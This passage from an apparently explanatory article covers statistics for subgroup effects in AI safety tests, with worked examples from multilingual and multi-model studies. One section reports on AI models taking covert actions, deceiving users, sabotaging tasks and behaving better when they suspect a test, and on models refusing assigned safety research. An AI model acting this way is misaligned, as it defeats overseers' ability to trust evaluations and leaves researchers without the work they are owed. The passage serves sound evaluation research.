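Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the paired differences for single items, and let $n$ be the total number of items. The standard error of the pooled effect is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Each of two equal slices has $n/2$ items, so the standard error of its effect is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. For the difference between the slices,

$$SE_D = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

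When two slices have equal standard errors, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the pooled effect. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of items, detecting an interaction as large as the pooled effect takes about four times as much data. For example, if the effects are −6 and −2 points, each with a standard error of 2, their average is −4 with a standard error of 1.4, which is strong evidence that the intervention works. The difference between them is also 4 points, but its standard error is 2.8. An interaction half as large as the pooled effect would take 16 times as much data.

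The multiplier of four rises when the slices are unequal. If one slice contains a fraction $w$ of the items, the multiplier is $1/[w(1-w)]$, which is 6.25 for a slice with 20% of the items and 21 for a slice with 5%. In the safety prompt example, the English and Swahili effects differ by 2.5 points with a standard error of 2.0. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the developer would need about 5,000 requests in the same mix of languages, or 3,200 if half of them were in Swahili. The developer can still weight the languages 80% and 20% so that the extra Swahili requests don't distort the pooled effect.

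Many benchmarks are large enough to measure a pooled effect but too small to test for interactions. A non-significant interaction test on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the intervention works equally well in every slice.

### Differences that depend on the scale

Suppose a prompt reduces the unsafe rate from 20% to 10% in one slice and from 4% to 2% in another. The interaction looks large if the analyst compares differences, which are −10 and −2 points, but there is none if the analyst compares ratios, because the prompt halved the rate in both slices. Conversely, drops from 20% to 18% and from 4% to 2% are equal in points, but the first removes a tenth of the unsafe responses and the second removes half.

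Many studies use logistic regression, which compares odds (the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). In the first example, the prompt multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by 0.44 in one slice and 0.49 in the other, so a small interaction remains on the odds scale. If an intervention has an effect and two slices start from different rates, the effects must differ in percentage points, in ratio, or in both, so a report of an interaction has to name the scale used.

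Differences in percentage points are best for counting harm. Per 1,000 requests, the prompt in the first example prevents 100 unsafe responses in one slice and 20 in the other. Ratios are often more useful for checking whether the prompt removes the same proportion of unsafe responses in each slice. The choice of measure doesn't affect whether an intervention helps in one slice and harms in another, because when a rate falls, the difference is negative and both the ratio and the odds ratio are below 1.

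### Six models in four configurations

Gringras's study contains examples of each kind of interaction. The figures here come from the 1 October 2026 version, which uses a language model to score refusals instead of the keyword rules used in an earlier version.

Gringras tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on 2,617 items. The items included 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, 800 from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and 500 on sycophancy. The other 500 were prompts from XSTest and a similar benchmark, OR-Bench, and three quarters of them were harmless.

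Each model answered in four configurations. In the direct configuration, it responded to the item once. In ReAct, it could reason in steps and use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search. In the multi-agent configuration, a second call to the same model, the critic, checked the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the model could then revise its answer once. In map-reduce, the model split the task into parts, worked on them separately and combined the results. These are ways of deploying a model, and only the critic closely resembles a safety intervention.

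After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. The largest exclusion was 2,000 sycophancy answers from an older Gemini model, so the results for Gemini 3 Pro cover only three benchmarks. Gringras reports safe responses, so a positive change in the results below is an improvement.

Overall, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. Gringras had preregistered an equivalence margin of 2 points, below which he would treat differences as negligible. The 90% intervals for ReAct (−1.2 to −0.3) and the critic (−1.4 to −0.3) both fell within that margin. Both differences were also statistically significant, so they are probably real but small.

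Equivalence on average doesn't imply equivalence in each slice. Of the 12 comparisons between a configuration and direct answers on a single benchmark, only four fell within the equivalence margin, and only one of those four involved the critic. Interaction tests clearly showed that the configurations' effects varied by model and by benchmark. If the effects had been the same for all models, the test statistic would have been around 15, but it was 493. The statistic for benchmarks was 938, against an expected value of 9.

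The most striking reversal was in sycophancy. The table gives the percentage of answers that resisted the user's stated opinion:

| Model | Direct | With critic | Map-reduce | Change under map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 50.2 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 37.0 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 31.8 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
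| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 15.6 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 36.0 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

The pooled change of 0.4 points describes neither Opus nor Llama. With about 500 questions per model, the standard errors of their changes are roughly 3.1 and 2.5 points, even without pairing. Their changes differ by 35.6 points, with a standard error of 3.9, which is too large a gap to result from picking the two most extreme of five models. By the same calculation, the other three models' changes are compatible with zero.

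Part of the damage from map-reduce is a measurement problem. When the model split up a multiple-choice question, the answer options rarely reached the calls that worked on the parts. When Gringras restored the options on 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the lost safety, but Llama 4 recovered none. The check did not include sycophancy questions, so it can't explain the reversal on those questions.

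Map-reduce also had opposite effects on different benchmarks, lowering the safe rate by 19.3 points on TruthfulQA and raising it by 8.4 points on XSTest and OR-Bench. Even that improvement was mixed, because GPT-5.2 wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts (37.1%, down from 57.1%) but Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful ones (83.2%, down from 94.4%). Harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones three to one in this test, so a model can score as safer just by refusing less.

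In these data too, the comparison between models depends on the scale. Over all four benchmarks, map-reduce raised the unsafe rate by almost the same amount in Opus (15.5 points) and DeepSeek (15.1 points). But in relative terms, the rate doubled in Opus, from 14.8% to 30.3%, and rose by half in DeepSeek, from 29.8% to 44.9%. Starting rates also limit how far a score can move. Llama 4 resisted sycophancy in only 11% of direct answers, so it could not have lost 16.8 points as Opus did.

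The configuration explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, but a developer can't ignore it, because large effects in opposite directions mostly cancel in an average. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single composite safety score, on a scale from 0 (the score would not generalise to other test conditions) to 1 (it would generalise perfectly). The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. That interval includes both a score that doesn't generalise at all and one that generalises well, so it is a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy a model.

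### What the critic changed

The critic has a pooled effect of −0.8 points but causes a large loss in one slice. Some BBQ questions are ambiguous, meaning that the passage doesn't contain the answer and the correct response is that it cannot be determined. For the rest, the answer is in the passage.

| Slice | Direct | With critic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 83.5 | 87.6 | +4.1 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8 | 36.0 | +2.1 |
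| BBQ, ambiguous | 96.8 | 98.6 | +1.8 |
| BBQ, answer in the passage | 84.9 | 67.9 | −16.9 |

The changes are calculated from unrounded rates. The critic made little difference on harmless prompts, where wrongful refusals rose from 30.9% to 32.0%. The BBQ questions whose answer is in the passage make up about 16% of the data. Without them, the pooled effect would be a gain of about 2 points.

A follow-up experiment suggests why. Gringras took 300 BBQ questions and gave the reviewing steps instructions of varying strictness, while keeping the number of calls constant. Mild instructions changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Aggressive instructions to look for bias reduced it in all six, by 2.3 points in Opus and 22.0 in Mistral. On questions with an answer in the passage, the share of responses that it could not be determined rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. The wording of the review,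 more than the extra calls, seems to have made the models too cautious. (These results are descriptive, because Gringras did not run the tests he had planned for them.)

The loss on BBQ is therefore probably a loss of usefulness more than an increase in prejudice. Similarly, the cautious medical prompt in Afrasyab's study reduced overconfident answers but also correct diagnoses. However, a strict reviewer helped on TruthfulQA, where aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions improved accuracy in all six models, by 0.4 to 18.7 points. A developer might reasonably use a critic for factual questions and leave it out when the model only has to read an answer from a document.

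### Safety gain and cost in six languages

Comparisons between languages need a baseline in each language. A safety-trained model may answer badly in Thai because of its safety training, or because it is weaker in Thai overall. To separate these causes, *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four open models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B) with altered copies. The alteration removes a single direction in the model's internal computations that drives refusals, and it leaves most other abilities intact.

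The researchers measured two quantities in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The "safety gain" is the altered copy's unsafe rate minus the original model's on jailbreak prompts, which try to get around safety training. The "safety cost" is the proportion of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts for which a judge, GPT-5-mini, found the altered copy's response more helpful than the original model's. An interaction is the safety cost in another language minus the safety cost in English.

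Most of the other languages had a higher cost than English, and many also had a smaller gain, which the researchers call a "double penalty." Chinese had nearly the same gain as English but a higher cost in most models. But with Llama 3.3, Thai had a slightly higher gain than English as well as a slightly higher cost. With Qwen3, some languages had a low cost, but only because the safety training had little effect in them.

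Refusals accounted for most of the loss in helpfulness on the hardest of the three benchmarks of harmless prompts. On the other two, the original models and the altered copies refused at similar rates, but the judge often preferred the altered copies, most commonly because their answers were more practical and covered more ground. Refusal rates alone would not have shown this difference in the answers.

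These are differences in size, and single comparisons are noisy. Each language had 300 harmless prompts per model, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.9 points, and the difference between two languages would have a standard error of 4.1 points if their prompts were independent. A consistent pattern across languages and models is better evidence than any one gap. However, all the comparisons use the same judge and the same machine translator, GPT-4o, and either could affect English differently from the other languages.

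The size of the safety gain also depends on whether researchers measure it in percentage points or as a proportion of the original unsafe rate. Suppose safety training reduces the unsafe rate from 60% to 6% in English and from 40% to 4% in Korean. The gain is 54 points in English and 36 in Korean, but training removes 90% of unsafe responses in both languages, and Korean ends with the lower unsafe rate. Researchers need to report the unsafe rates as well as the gain to show that a language has weaker protection.

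### An English instruction that backfired in Japanese

In *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, Fukui (2026) makes the stronger claim that a safety intervention helps in some languages and harms in others. ("Iatrogenesis" is harm from medical treatment.) Fukui ran simulations in which ten copies of a language model played people in a closed residential facility. Over 15 turns, scripted events introduced sexual coercion, the exclusion of people who resisted, and enforced silence.

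The intervention was an instruction of about 200 tokens that told a simulated person to refuse to take part in harm, protect vulnerable people and keep reasoning ethically under social pressure. Fukui varied how many of the ten simulated people received it. The instruction stayed in English whatever the language of the conversation, as often happens in real products.

A program then counted three things in the transcripts: sexual words, protective words, and private monologue, which it recognised by parentheses or asterisks. Fukui converted each count to a $z$-score, the number of standard deviations above or below an average, and combined them into an index of "collective pathology":

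$$CPI = z(\text{monologue}) + z(\text{sexual}) - z(\text{protective})$$

A "dissociation" index, which adds monologue and protective words and subtracts sexual words, rose with the instruction in 15 of 16 languages. But the instruction asks for protective behaviour, so we would expect the index to rise somewhat even if nothing was wrong.

The first study used Llama 3.3 70B and ran 15 simulations for each combination of language and number of instructed characters. In English, the pathology index fell from +1.27 when nobody had the instruction to −1.22 when everyone did. In Japanese, it rose from −0.52 to +1.00. Fukui tested each language separately and found $p$-values below 0.001 for English and 0.038 for Japanese. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the two changes differ by 4.0 with a standard error of about 0.85, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.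 The evidence that the instruction did harm in Japanese is much weaker.

The index's units are also unclear. According to the paper, Fukui calculated the $z$-scores separately within each combination of condition and language. That would make the average for every combination zero, so the published figures must use a different scaling. If he standardised each language separately, one unit of the index would mean different things in English and Japanese.

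The second study extended the test to 16 languages and 1,174 simulations. In its first stage, the index rose in eight languages, most in Dutch (+1.87), Italian (+1.52) and French (+1.23). It fell in the other eight, most in English (−2.49), Russian (−1.83) and Turkish (−1.64). Some changes were small, such as +0.15 in Korean and −0.32 in Portuguese, so a few languages could easily be in the wrong group by chance.

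Fukui then preregistered a test of whether the two groups would respond differently and ran more simulations with three, five or seven instructed characters. The interaction was significant ($p$ = 0.0003), but the index fell clearly in one group and showed no significant trend in the other. This supports the view that the instruction helps in some languages and does little in others, but not that its effect generally reverses. Even this difference may be overstated if the interaction test, like Fukui's main analysis of dissociation, included simulations from both stages. It would then have partly reused the data that had defined the groups, which would tend to produce an interaction even from noise.

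More basically, the index may not measure pathology. The two groups of languages differed significantly in monologue but not in sexual or protective words, so what Fukui calls pathology was mostly an increase in text between parentheses or asterisks. He interprets this as withdrawal from the group, but such text could also describe gestures or reflect how writers in a language usually punctuate dialogue. Other behaviour in Japanese improved. When the script imposed silence, 74% of responses were refusals if the whole group had the instruction, compared with 52% if none of it did.

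Fukui compared the keyword counts with manual labels for 200 utterances and found good agreement. But no native speakers reviewed the translated materials, and keyword scoring can be misleading. When Gringras scored the same responses with a language-model judge instead of keyword rules, the measured change in DeepSeek's behaviour went from −14.2 points to +3.6.

The last study repeated the English and Japanese tests on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Next-80B, with ten simulations per condition. In English, the index fell for both models, but the drop was significant only for GPT-4o-mini. In Japanese, it fell slightly for both ($p = 0.27$ and $0.75$), so neither model reproduced the reversal.

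These results are hard to interpret because the manipulation checks failed. A manipulation check tests whether an intervention changed the behaviour it directly targets. Fukui required the instruction to increase protective words by more than 20%. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini with the instruction used 0.74 times as many in Japanese and the same number in English, while Qwen used 0.99 and 1.17 times as many. Llama had used 1.63 times as many in Japanese and 2.41 times as many in English. The later models may not have reversed in Japanese because the instruction did not increase their protective words enough, so the study neither confirms nor refutes the original finding.

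### When to believe a subgroup claim

Medical researchers have long had to decide which subgroup claims to trust. *Credibility of claims of subgroup effects in randomised controlled trials* (Sun, Briel and colleagues, 2012) assessed 64 trials from 2007 that claimed a subgroup effect on their main outcome. Half of the trials reported testing for an interaction, and only six showed a significant one. Researchers had clearly specified the hypothesis in advance in 26 trials and correctly predicted the direction of the effect in four. Of the 64 claims, 54 met four or fewer of the reviewers' ten credibility criteria. Of the 20 most strongly stated claims, only three met more than five.

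The criteria carry over to safety tests with small changes. Here they are applied to Fukui's claim that the instruction backfires in Japanese:

| Criterion | The Japanese result |
|---|---|
| The characteristic was fixed before treatment | Yes. Fukui set the language before each simulation. |
| Researchers balanced the arms within each subgroup | Yes. Each condition had 15 simulations in each language. |
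| They stated the hypothesis in advance | No. The first study was exploratory. |
| They tested five or fewer subgroup hypotheses | Partly. There were two languages but several outcomes. |
| The interaction test is significant | Yes, by the calculation above ($z$ of about 4.7). |
| The interaction is independent of any others | Not applicable. Language was the only subgroup variable. |
| They correctly predicted the direction | No. Fukui had not expected a reversal. |
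| Related studies agree | No. Two other models showed no reversal, though their manipulation checks failed. |
| Related outcomes agree | No. Refusals increased. |
| Indirect evidence supports the effect | Weakly. |

The indirect evidence is that about 89% of protective speech in Japanese appealed to group harmony, compared with 41% in English. Fukui argues that such appeals leave coercion unchallenged, which could plausibly explain why the instruction would help less in Japanese. But the proportion was 89% with or without the instruction, so it does not by itself explain why the instruction would make things worse.

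It is unclear whether the second study took new measurements in Japanese and English, so its reported rise of 0.77 in Japanese may not be a replication. That number matches the standardised effect from the first study, and the second study's English figure of −2.49 matches the first study's raw difference.

The result clearly meets three of the ten criteria. It is reasonable to believe the instruction affected this index differently in English and Japanese for Llama 3.3, but not that English safety instructions generally cause harm in Japanese.

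The criteria shouldn't be used as a mechanical score. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria rest on logic and expert agreement, with little empirical evidence that claims meeting more of them are more often true. A later medical checklist, ICEMAN, contains similar questions and ends with an overall judgement of credibility. If a claim fails the criteria on advance planning, researchers can remedy this more easily in AI testing than in medicine, where a new trial can take years. They could write down the predicted reversal, rerun the simulations in both languages on several current models, and have native speakers judge the transcripts without knowing which ones included the instruction.

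## Slices defined by how the model responded

Evaluators may sort runs by whether the model says it is in a test, refuses the task or gives an unreadable answer. These are called post-intervention slices because the intervention can change which slice a run falls into. The two arms of such a slice may therefore contain runs on different items, even if the whole test used identical items. The language of a request doesn't depend on how the model responds, so it is the same in both arms.

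Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 tasks before and after some extra training, and the model misbehaves on the same 100 tasks both times. The training changes no action, but 50 of the misbehaving runs now include a remark such as "this may be a test." The developer considers those runs unrealistic and drops them:

| | Runs counted | Misbehaving | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
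| After training, all runs | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
| After training, without runs that mention a test | 950 | 50 | 5.3% |

The apparent effect is −4.7 points with a standard error of about 1.2, so this false result would pass an ordinary significance test, and more runs would only make it look more certain.

Let $p$ be the misbehaviour rate over all runs, $a$ the share of all runs that mention a test, and $a_m$ the share of misbehaving runs that do. After dropping, the rate is

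$$p \times \frac{1 - a_m}{1 - a}$$

which is 10% × 0.50/0.95 in the example. Dropping leaves the rate unchanged only if misbehaving runs mention tests as often as other runs do. If 450 of the well-behaved runs had mentioned a test instead, the rate would have risen to 100/550, or 18.2%, and the same training would have looked dangerous.

Reporting both slices does not solve the problem. Suppose that before training, the model misbehaves in 90 of 900 silent runs (10%) and in 50 of the 100 runs where it mentions a test (50%). Training then makes it mention a test in 50 of the silent runs, including 15 where it misbehaves. The misbehavior rate falls to 8.8% among silent runs and to 43.3% among the others, although the model's actions have not changed in any run. Epidemiologists call this the Will Rogers phenomenon.

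Medical trials usually guard against this with intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to one treatment with everyone assigned to the other, including patients who stopped taking the drug. Here that means counting all 1,000 runs in each arm, which gives the correct effect of zero, and treating the share of runs that mention a test as a separate outcome. This analysis requires an outcome for every run, and it measures behaviour only under test conditions. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, the result may be correct for the test but a poor guide to deployment.

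Evaluators who do drop runs can at least report the result with and without them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, studied whether models admit in their written reasoning that they tailored an answer to someone's preferences. Models admitted this more often when the preference appeared in the user's message than when it came through a tool. Excluding runs that showed awareness of testing removed 2.7% of the user-message runs and 0.9% of the tool runs. No model's gap in admission rates shrank by more than 0.2 percentage points, so the exclusion doesn't explain the finding.

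### Anti-scheming training

Models' awareness of being tested complicates the results of an intervention against scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI tested the intervention with Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models for deception. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short set of rules before acting. The rules prohibit covert actions and require the model to report violations.

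The researchers measured covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, built separately from the training environments by different people. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, the researchers' announcement, also gives the rates at which the models said they might be in an evaluation:

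| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Stated awareness of testing | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The announcement says that greater awareness of testing probably caused part of the reduction. If both rows of the table cover the same runs, they put a rough limit on the size of that part. If every trained o3 run that mentioned testing would otherwise have included a covert action, the rate after training would have been 4.9%, still 8.1 points lower than before. For o4-mini, it would have been 5.8%, or 2.9 points lower. Stated awareness could therefore explain at most about a third of the reduction in o3 and two thirds in o4-mini. Unstated awareness could explain more.

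The same training had a smaller effect on conversations chosen to resemble ordinary ChatGPT use, where a typical deception is falsely claiming to have finished a task. Deception in these conversations fell by about half, from 31.4% to 14.2%, while covert actions fell by 97%. OpenAI says awareness of being tested may be one reason for the difference, but cautions that the two measurements used different methods.

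To find out whether awareness affects behaviour, the researchers edited the models' reasoning. Inserting remarks such as "This might be an alignment test" made covert actions less common, and removing such remarks made them more common. This is better evidence than comparing unedited runs with and without such remarks, because an implausible task could cause both the remark and the good behaviour.

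The edits show that the remarks matter, but not how much of the training's effect depends on them. A direct test would compare the original and trained models twice, once with the remarks removed and once with them inserted, to see how much the effect of training changes. Even then, the model may still recognize the test after a sentence is deleted, and an inserted sentence may work partly as a reminder to behave well.

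The study also covered a fairly easy case. According to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about the work, the researchers did not prompt or train the models to resist the anti-scheming training. In a separate stress test, they trained a version of o4-mini to sabotage GPT-5 covertly. Anti-scheming training then mostly suppressed the sabotage, but further probing found cases of it.

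Awareness can also rise without any safety training. In an experimental OpenAI training run aimed only at capabilities, stated awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* found that one stage of an open model's training raised stated awareness, the next sharply reduced it and the last raised it again. Extending the last stage by about three weeks roughly doubled it. When a developer compares a new model that has a safety intervention with an older one that lacks it, the two models may therefore also differ in awareness.

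### Newer models and unstated awareness

Later work has tried to change a model's awareness of being tested by steering the model instead of editing its written reasoning. In steering, researchers strengthen or weaken a pattern in the model's internal activity while it runs. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment that weakened patterns associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, after which the model mentioned testing less and misbehaved more. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's report that suppressing awareness in Opus 4.6 modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, with limited effects on other tests.

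Anthropic's other explanation for the Opus result is that the model may recognise misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, and might do the same in real use. If so, suppressing this pattern would disable a genuine safeguard, and the measured increase would overstate the risk in deployment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found that strong steering made Qwen3-32B return empty responses in some settings, and these form another post-intervention slice.

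The size of the effect is disputed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding or removing stated awareness had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. It also cites research in which steering changed safety-relevant behaviour in directions that varied by model. The results for o3 and o4-mini may therefore not apply to other models.

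A fall in stated awareness also doesn't necessarily mean that a model recognises fewer tests. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An analyst who dropped runs that mention a test would therefore remove fewer from Opus 4.6, even though it is better at recognising tests.

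Forkast, a trade news site, reports a similar fall in Apollo's tests of OpenAI models, from 43% of samples for a version of GPT-5.5 to 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Dropping those samples would leave 57% of the GPT-5.5 version's runs and 84% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a follow-up that OpenAI also published, found that reasoning about the test situation had increased during capabilities training in o3 and newer models.

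To study unstated evaluation awareness directly, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be an evaluation. They also trained it not to discuss evaluation in its reasoning. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the sign appeared in 99.9% of answers. The reasoning mentioned a test question in 20% of cases and never mentioned an evaluator's intentions.

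The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that it ranks a run with the sign above a run without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best versions of three kinds of method had median scores of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 across four benchmarks. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of many variants.

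The sign is an imperfect measure of awareness. It mostly tracked exam-like questions and appeared in only 5.0% of answers on HarmBench, where the original model's reasoning mentioned evaluators' intentions in 14.0% of runs. *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval* found that unstated awareness was rare in other specially trained models, which stated nearly all of their awareness unless told to answer without reasoning. It is still unknown how often ordinary models recognise tests silently, so analysts can't assume that a model was unaware just because it didn't mention testing.

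A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't always make the test unrepresentative. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment. A model that finds a task suspicious may find it equally suspicious in deployment, in which case dropping those runs would remove behaviour that users will see.

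### Refusals and repeated attempts

Some test software selects runs while the test is still in progress. AISI's evaluations used Petri, in which one language model plays the user and simulates the outside tools for the model under test. If the tested model refuses or says it is in a test, the simulating model can return to an earlier point and try again, so one test can have several branches. Souly and colleagues report whether a behaviour occurred in the last branch, whether it occurred in any branch, and its average frequency across branches.

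These measures can differ a lot. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of mentioning a test in each branch, only a mention triggers another attempt, and the software allows three attempts. Then 30% of tests have a mention in some branch, 2.7% have one in the last branch, and the share of branches with a mention, calculated for each test and then averaged across tests, is 17.4%. An intervention that halved the chance of a mention in each branch to 15% would lower the any-branch measure by 15 percentage points but the last-branch measure by only 2.4.

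Refusals can also weaken a reassuring result. AISI asked four models to help with AI safety research and looked for sabotage. It found none, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused the work. A model that refuses openly has little opportunity to sabotage the task secretly. With no sabotage in 300 independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the sabotage rate is about 1%. If the model refused in half of those runs, the upper limit for the tasks it accepted would be about 2%.

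An intervention that increases refusals can lower the overall sabotage rate without making the model more trustworthy on the tasks it accepts. The overall rate is still the right measure of sabotage per request, and reporting the refusal rate beside it lets readers see where the improvement came from.

### Unreadable answers

In the fine-tuning study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, models trained to answer science or reading questions with a single letter or word sometimes answered safety questions the same way. One model responded "FALSE" to a request for help destroying the evidence of a murder, and the judge, Llama Guard 3, wrongly labelled the response unsafe. The judge often made this mistake with Qwen 4B. After ordinary training on school science, the most accurate version of that model had a harmful rate of 48.7%, compared with 27.0% before fine-tuning.

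Analysts could keep the judge's labels for unreadable answers, drop those answers, or count them separately. To see how much the choice matters, suppose ordinary fine-tuning leaves 400 of 1,000 answers readable, 60 of them harmful, and the judge labels 400 of the 600 unreadable answers unsafe. A protective method leaves 950 answers readable, 95 of them harmful, and the judge labels 30 of the 50 unreadable answers unsafe.

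| Unreadable answers | Ordinary fine-tuning | Protective method | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the judge's labels | 46.0% | 12.5% | −33.5 |
| Drop them | 15.0% | 10.0% | −5.0 |
| Count them as not harmful | 6.0% | 9.5% | +3.5 |

If we keep the labels, we count the judge's errors as unsafe responses. If we drop the answers, we compare 400 prompts with 950, and the 400 may be unusually easy or hard. Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that incoherent responses should count as safe. This is reasonable if the outcome is whether the user received harmful help, but it would also make a model that answered every question with "C" count as perfectly safe.

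When unreadable answers are counted separately, ordinary fine-tuning gives 6.0% harmful, 34.0% safe and 60.0% unreadable answers, and the protective method gives 9.5%, 85.5% and 5.0%. The protective method produces more harmful answers because far more of its answers are readable. A developer could reasonably prefer either version, depending on how severe the harm is, but no single rate in the table shows the trade-off.

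Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They calculated it with GPT-2 and found that the judged harmful rate for Qwen 4B rose with perplexity. Perplexity can flag garbled text but may miss a fluent reply to the wrong question. They also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the fine-tuning task, such as multiple choice, so that a one-letter answer has a clear meaning.

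### Runs whose status would not change

Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients die before the outcome is measured. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* explains that a trial measuring quality of life after one year has no defined outcome for patients who died during the year. Comparing only the survivors can mislead if the treatment affected who survived.

Principal stratification, which Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed, sorts patients by what would happen to them under both treatments. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* lists the four groups: those who would survive either way, only if treated, only if untreated, or not at all. These groups are called principal strata. Because treatment can't change which one a patient belongs to, a stratum works like a characteristic measured beforehand. Let $S(1)$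 and $S(0)$ equal 1 if an answer would be readable with and without the intervention, and let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ equal 1 if it would be unsafe. The effect among answers that would be readable either way is

$$E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid S(1) = 1,\ S(0) = 1\,]$$

The members of the stratum are hard to identify. Researchers often assume monotonicity, which here means that the protective method never makes a readable answer unreadable. Under that assumption, all 400 prompts with readable answers under ordinary fine-tuning belong to the stratum, and 15% of those answers are harmful. With the protective method, the same 400 prompts are somewhere among the 950 that get readable answers. They could account for none of the 95 harmful answers or all of them, so their harmful rate could be anywhere from 0% to 23.8%, and the effect in the stratum could be anywhere from −15.0 to +8.8 points.

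If both arms used the same prompts, the developer can look up those 400 prompts in the other arm. But a prompt that gets a readable answer once may not get one the next time. The developer could run each prompt several times in both arms and keep only those that nearly always get readable answers in both. The measured effect would then apply only to those prompts, which may differ from the rest.

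Developers should measure the effect using fresh runs. Suppose each of 130 requests gets an unsafe response half the time. If a developer selects the 65 or so that failed in one baseline run and reruns them, the unsafe rate will fall from 100% to about 50% without any intervention.

Statisticians disagree about how useful principal strata are. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that the stratum is an unknown and possibly very small part of the population, and that the method needs assumptions that no real experiment could disprove. In a panel discussion at the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen made a similar point about an HIV vaccine. Researchers wanted to know its effect on the amount of virus in people who would become infected with or without it, but nobody could identify those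 people. Devan Mehrotra defended the method, which his team had used for the main analysis of a major trial. The vaccine was less likely to prevent infection, so its effect on people who became infected anyway was an important question.

Both positions have some merit in safety testing. Measuring the effect on answers that would be readable with or without the method can show whether it changes what a model says or only how often the model gives a readable answer. But a developer can't apply the method only to those answers, because the developer doesn't know when a request arrives whether its answer will be one of them. The decision to deploy the method for everyone therefore depends on the result over all runs.

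## False findings when many slices are tested

After testing a safety prompt on a whole benchmark, a developer can test it again on each language, harm category and source benchmark, but each additional test is a chance to mistake noise for an effect.

Suppose the prompt has no effect in any of $m$ slices, and the slices contain separate items, so their tests are independent. At the usual significance level of $\alpha = 0.05$, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive and a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. All $m$ tests find nothing with probability $(1-\alpha)^m$, so

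$$P(\text{at least one false positive}) = 1 - (1-\alpha)^m$$

If an intervention has no effect and each slice is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive (the family-wise error rate) is 23% for 5 slices, 40% for 10, 64% for 20 and 92% for 50. On average, half of the false positives will look like improvements, so a developer who tests a useless prompt on 20 slices has a 40% chance of finding at least one where it seems to work (1 − 0.975²⁰).

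The risk is usually lower when slices share items or contain translations of the same questions, because their test results tend to agree. If all 20 tests always had the same result, the risk would be 5%. However the tests are related, the risk cannot exceed $m\alpha$, the sum of the separate risks. Testing the same slice repeatedly as results come in adds more chances of error.

### Aspirin and star signs

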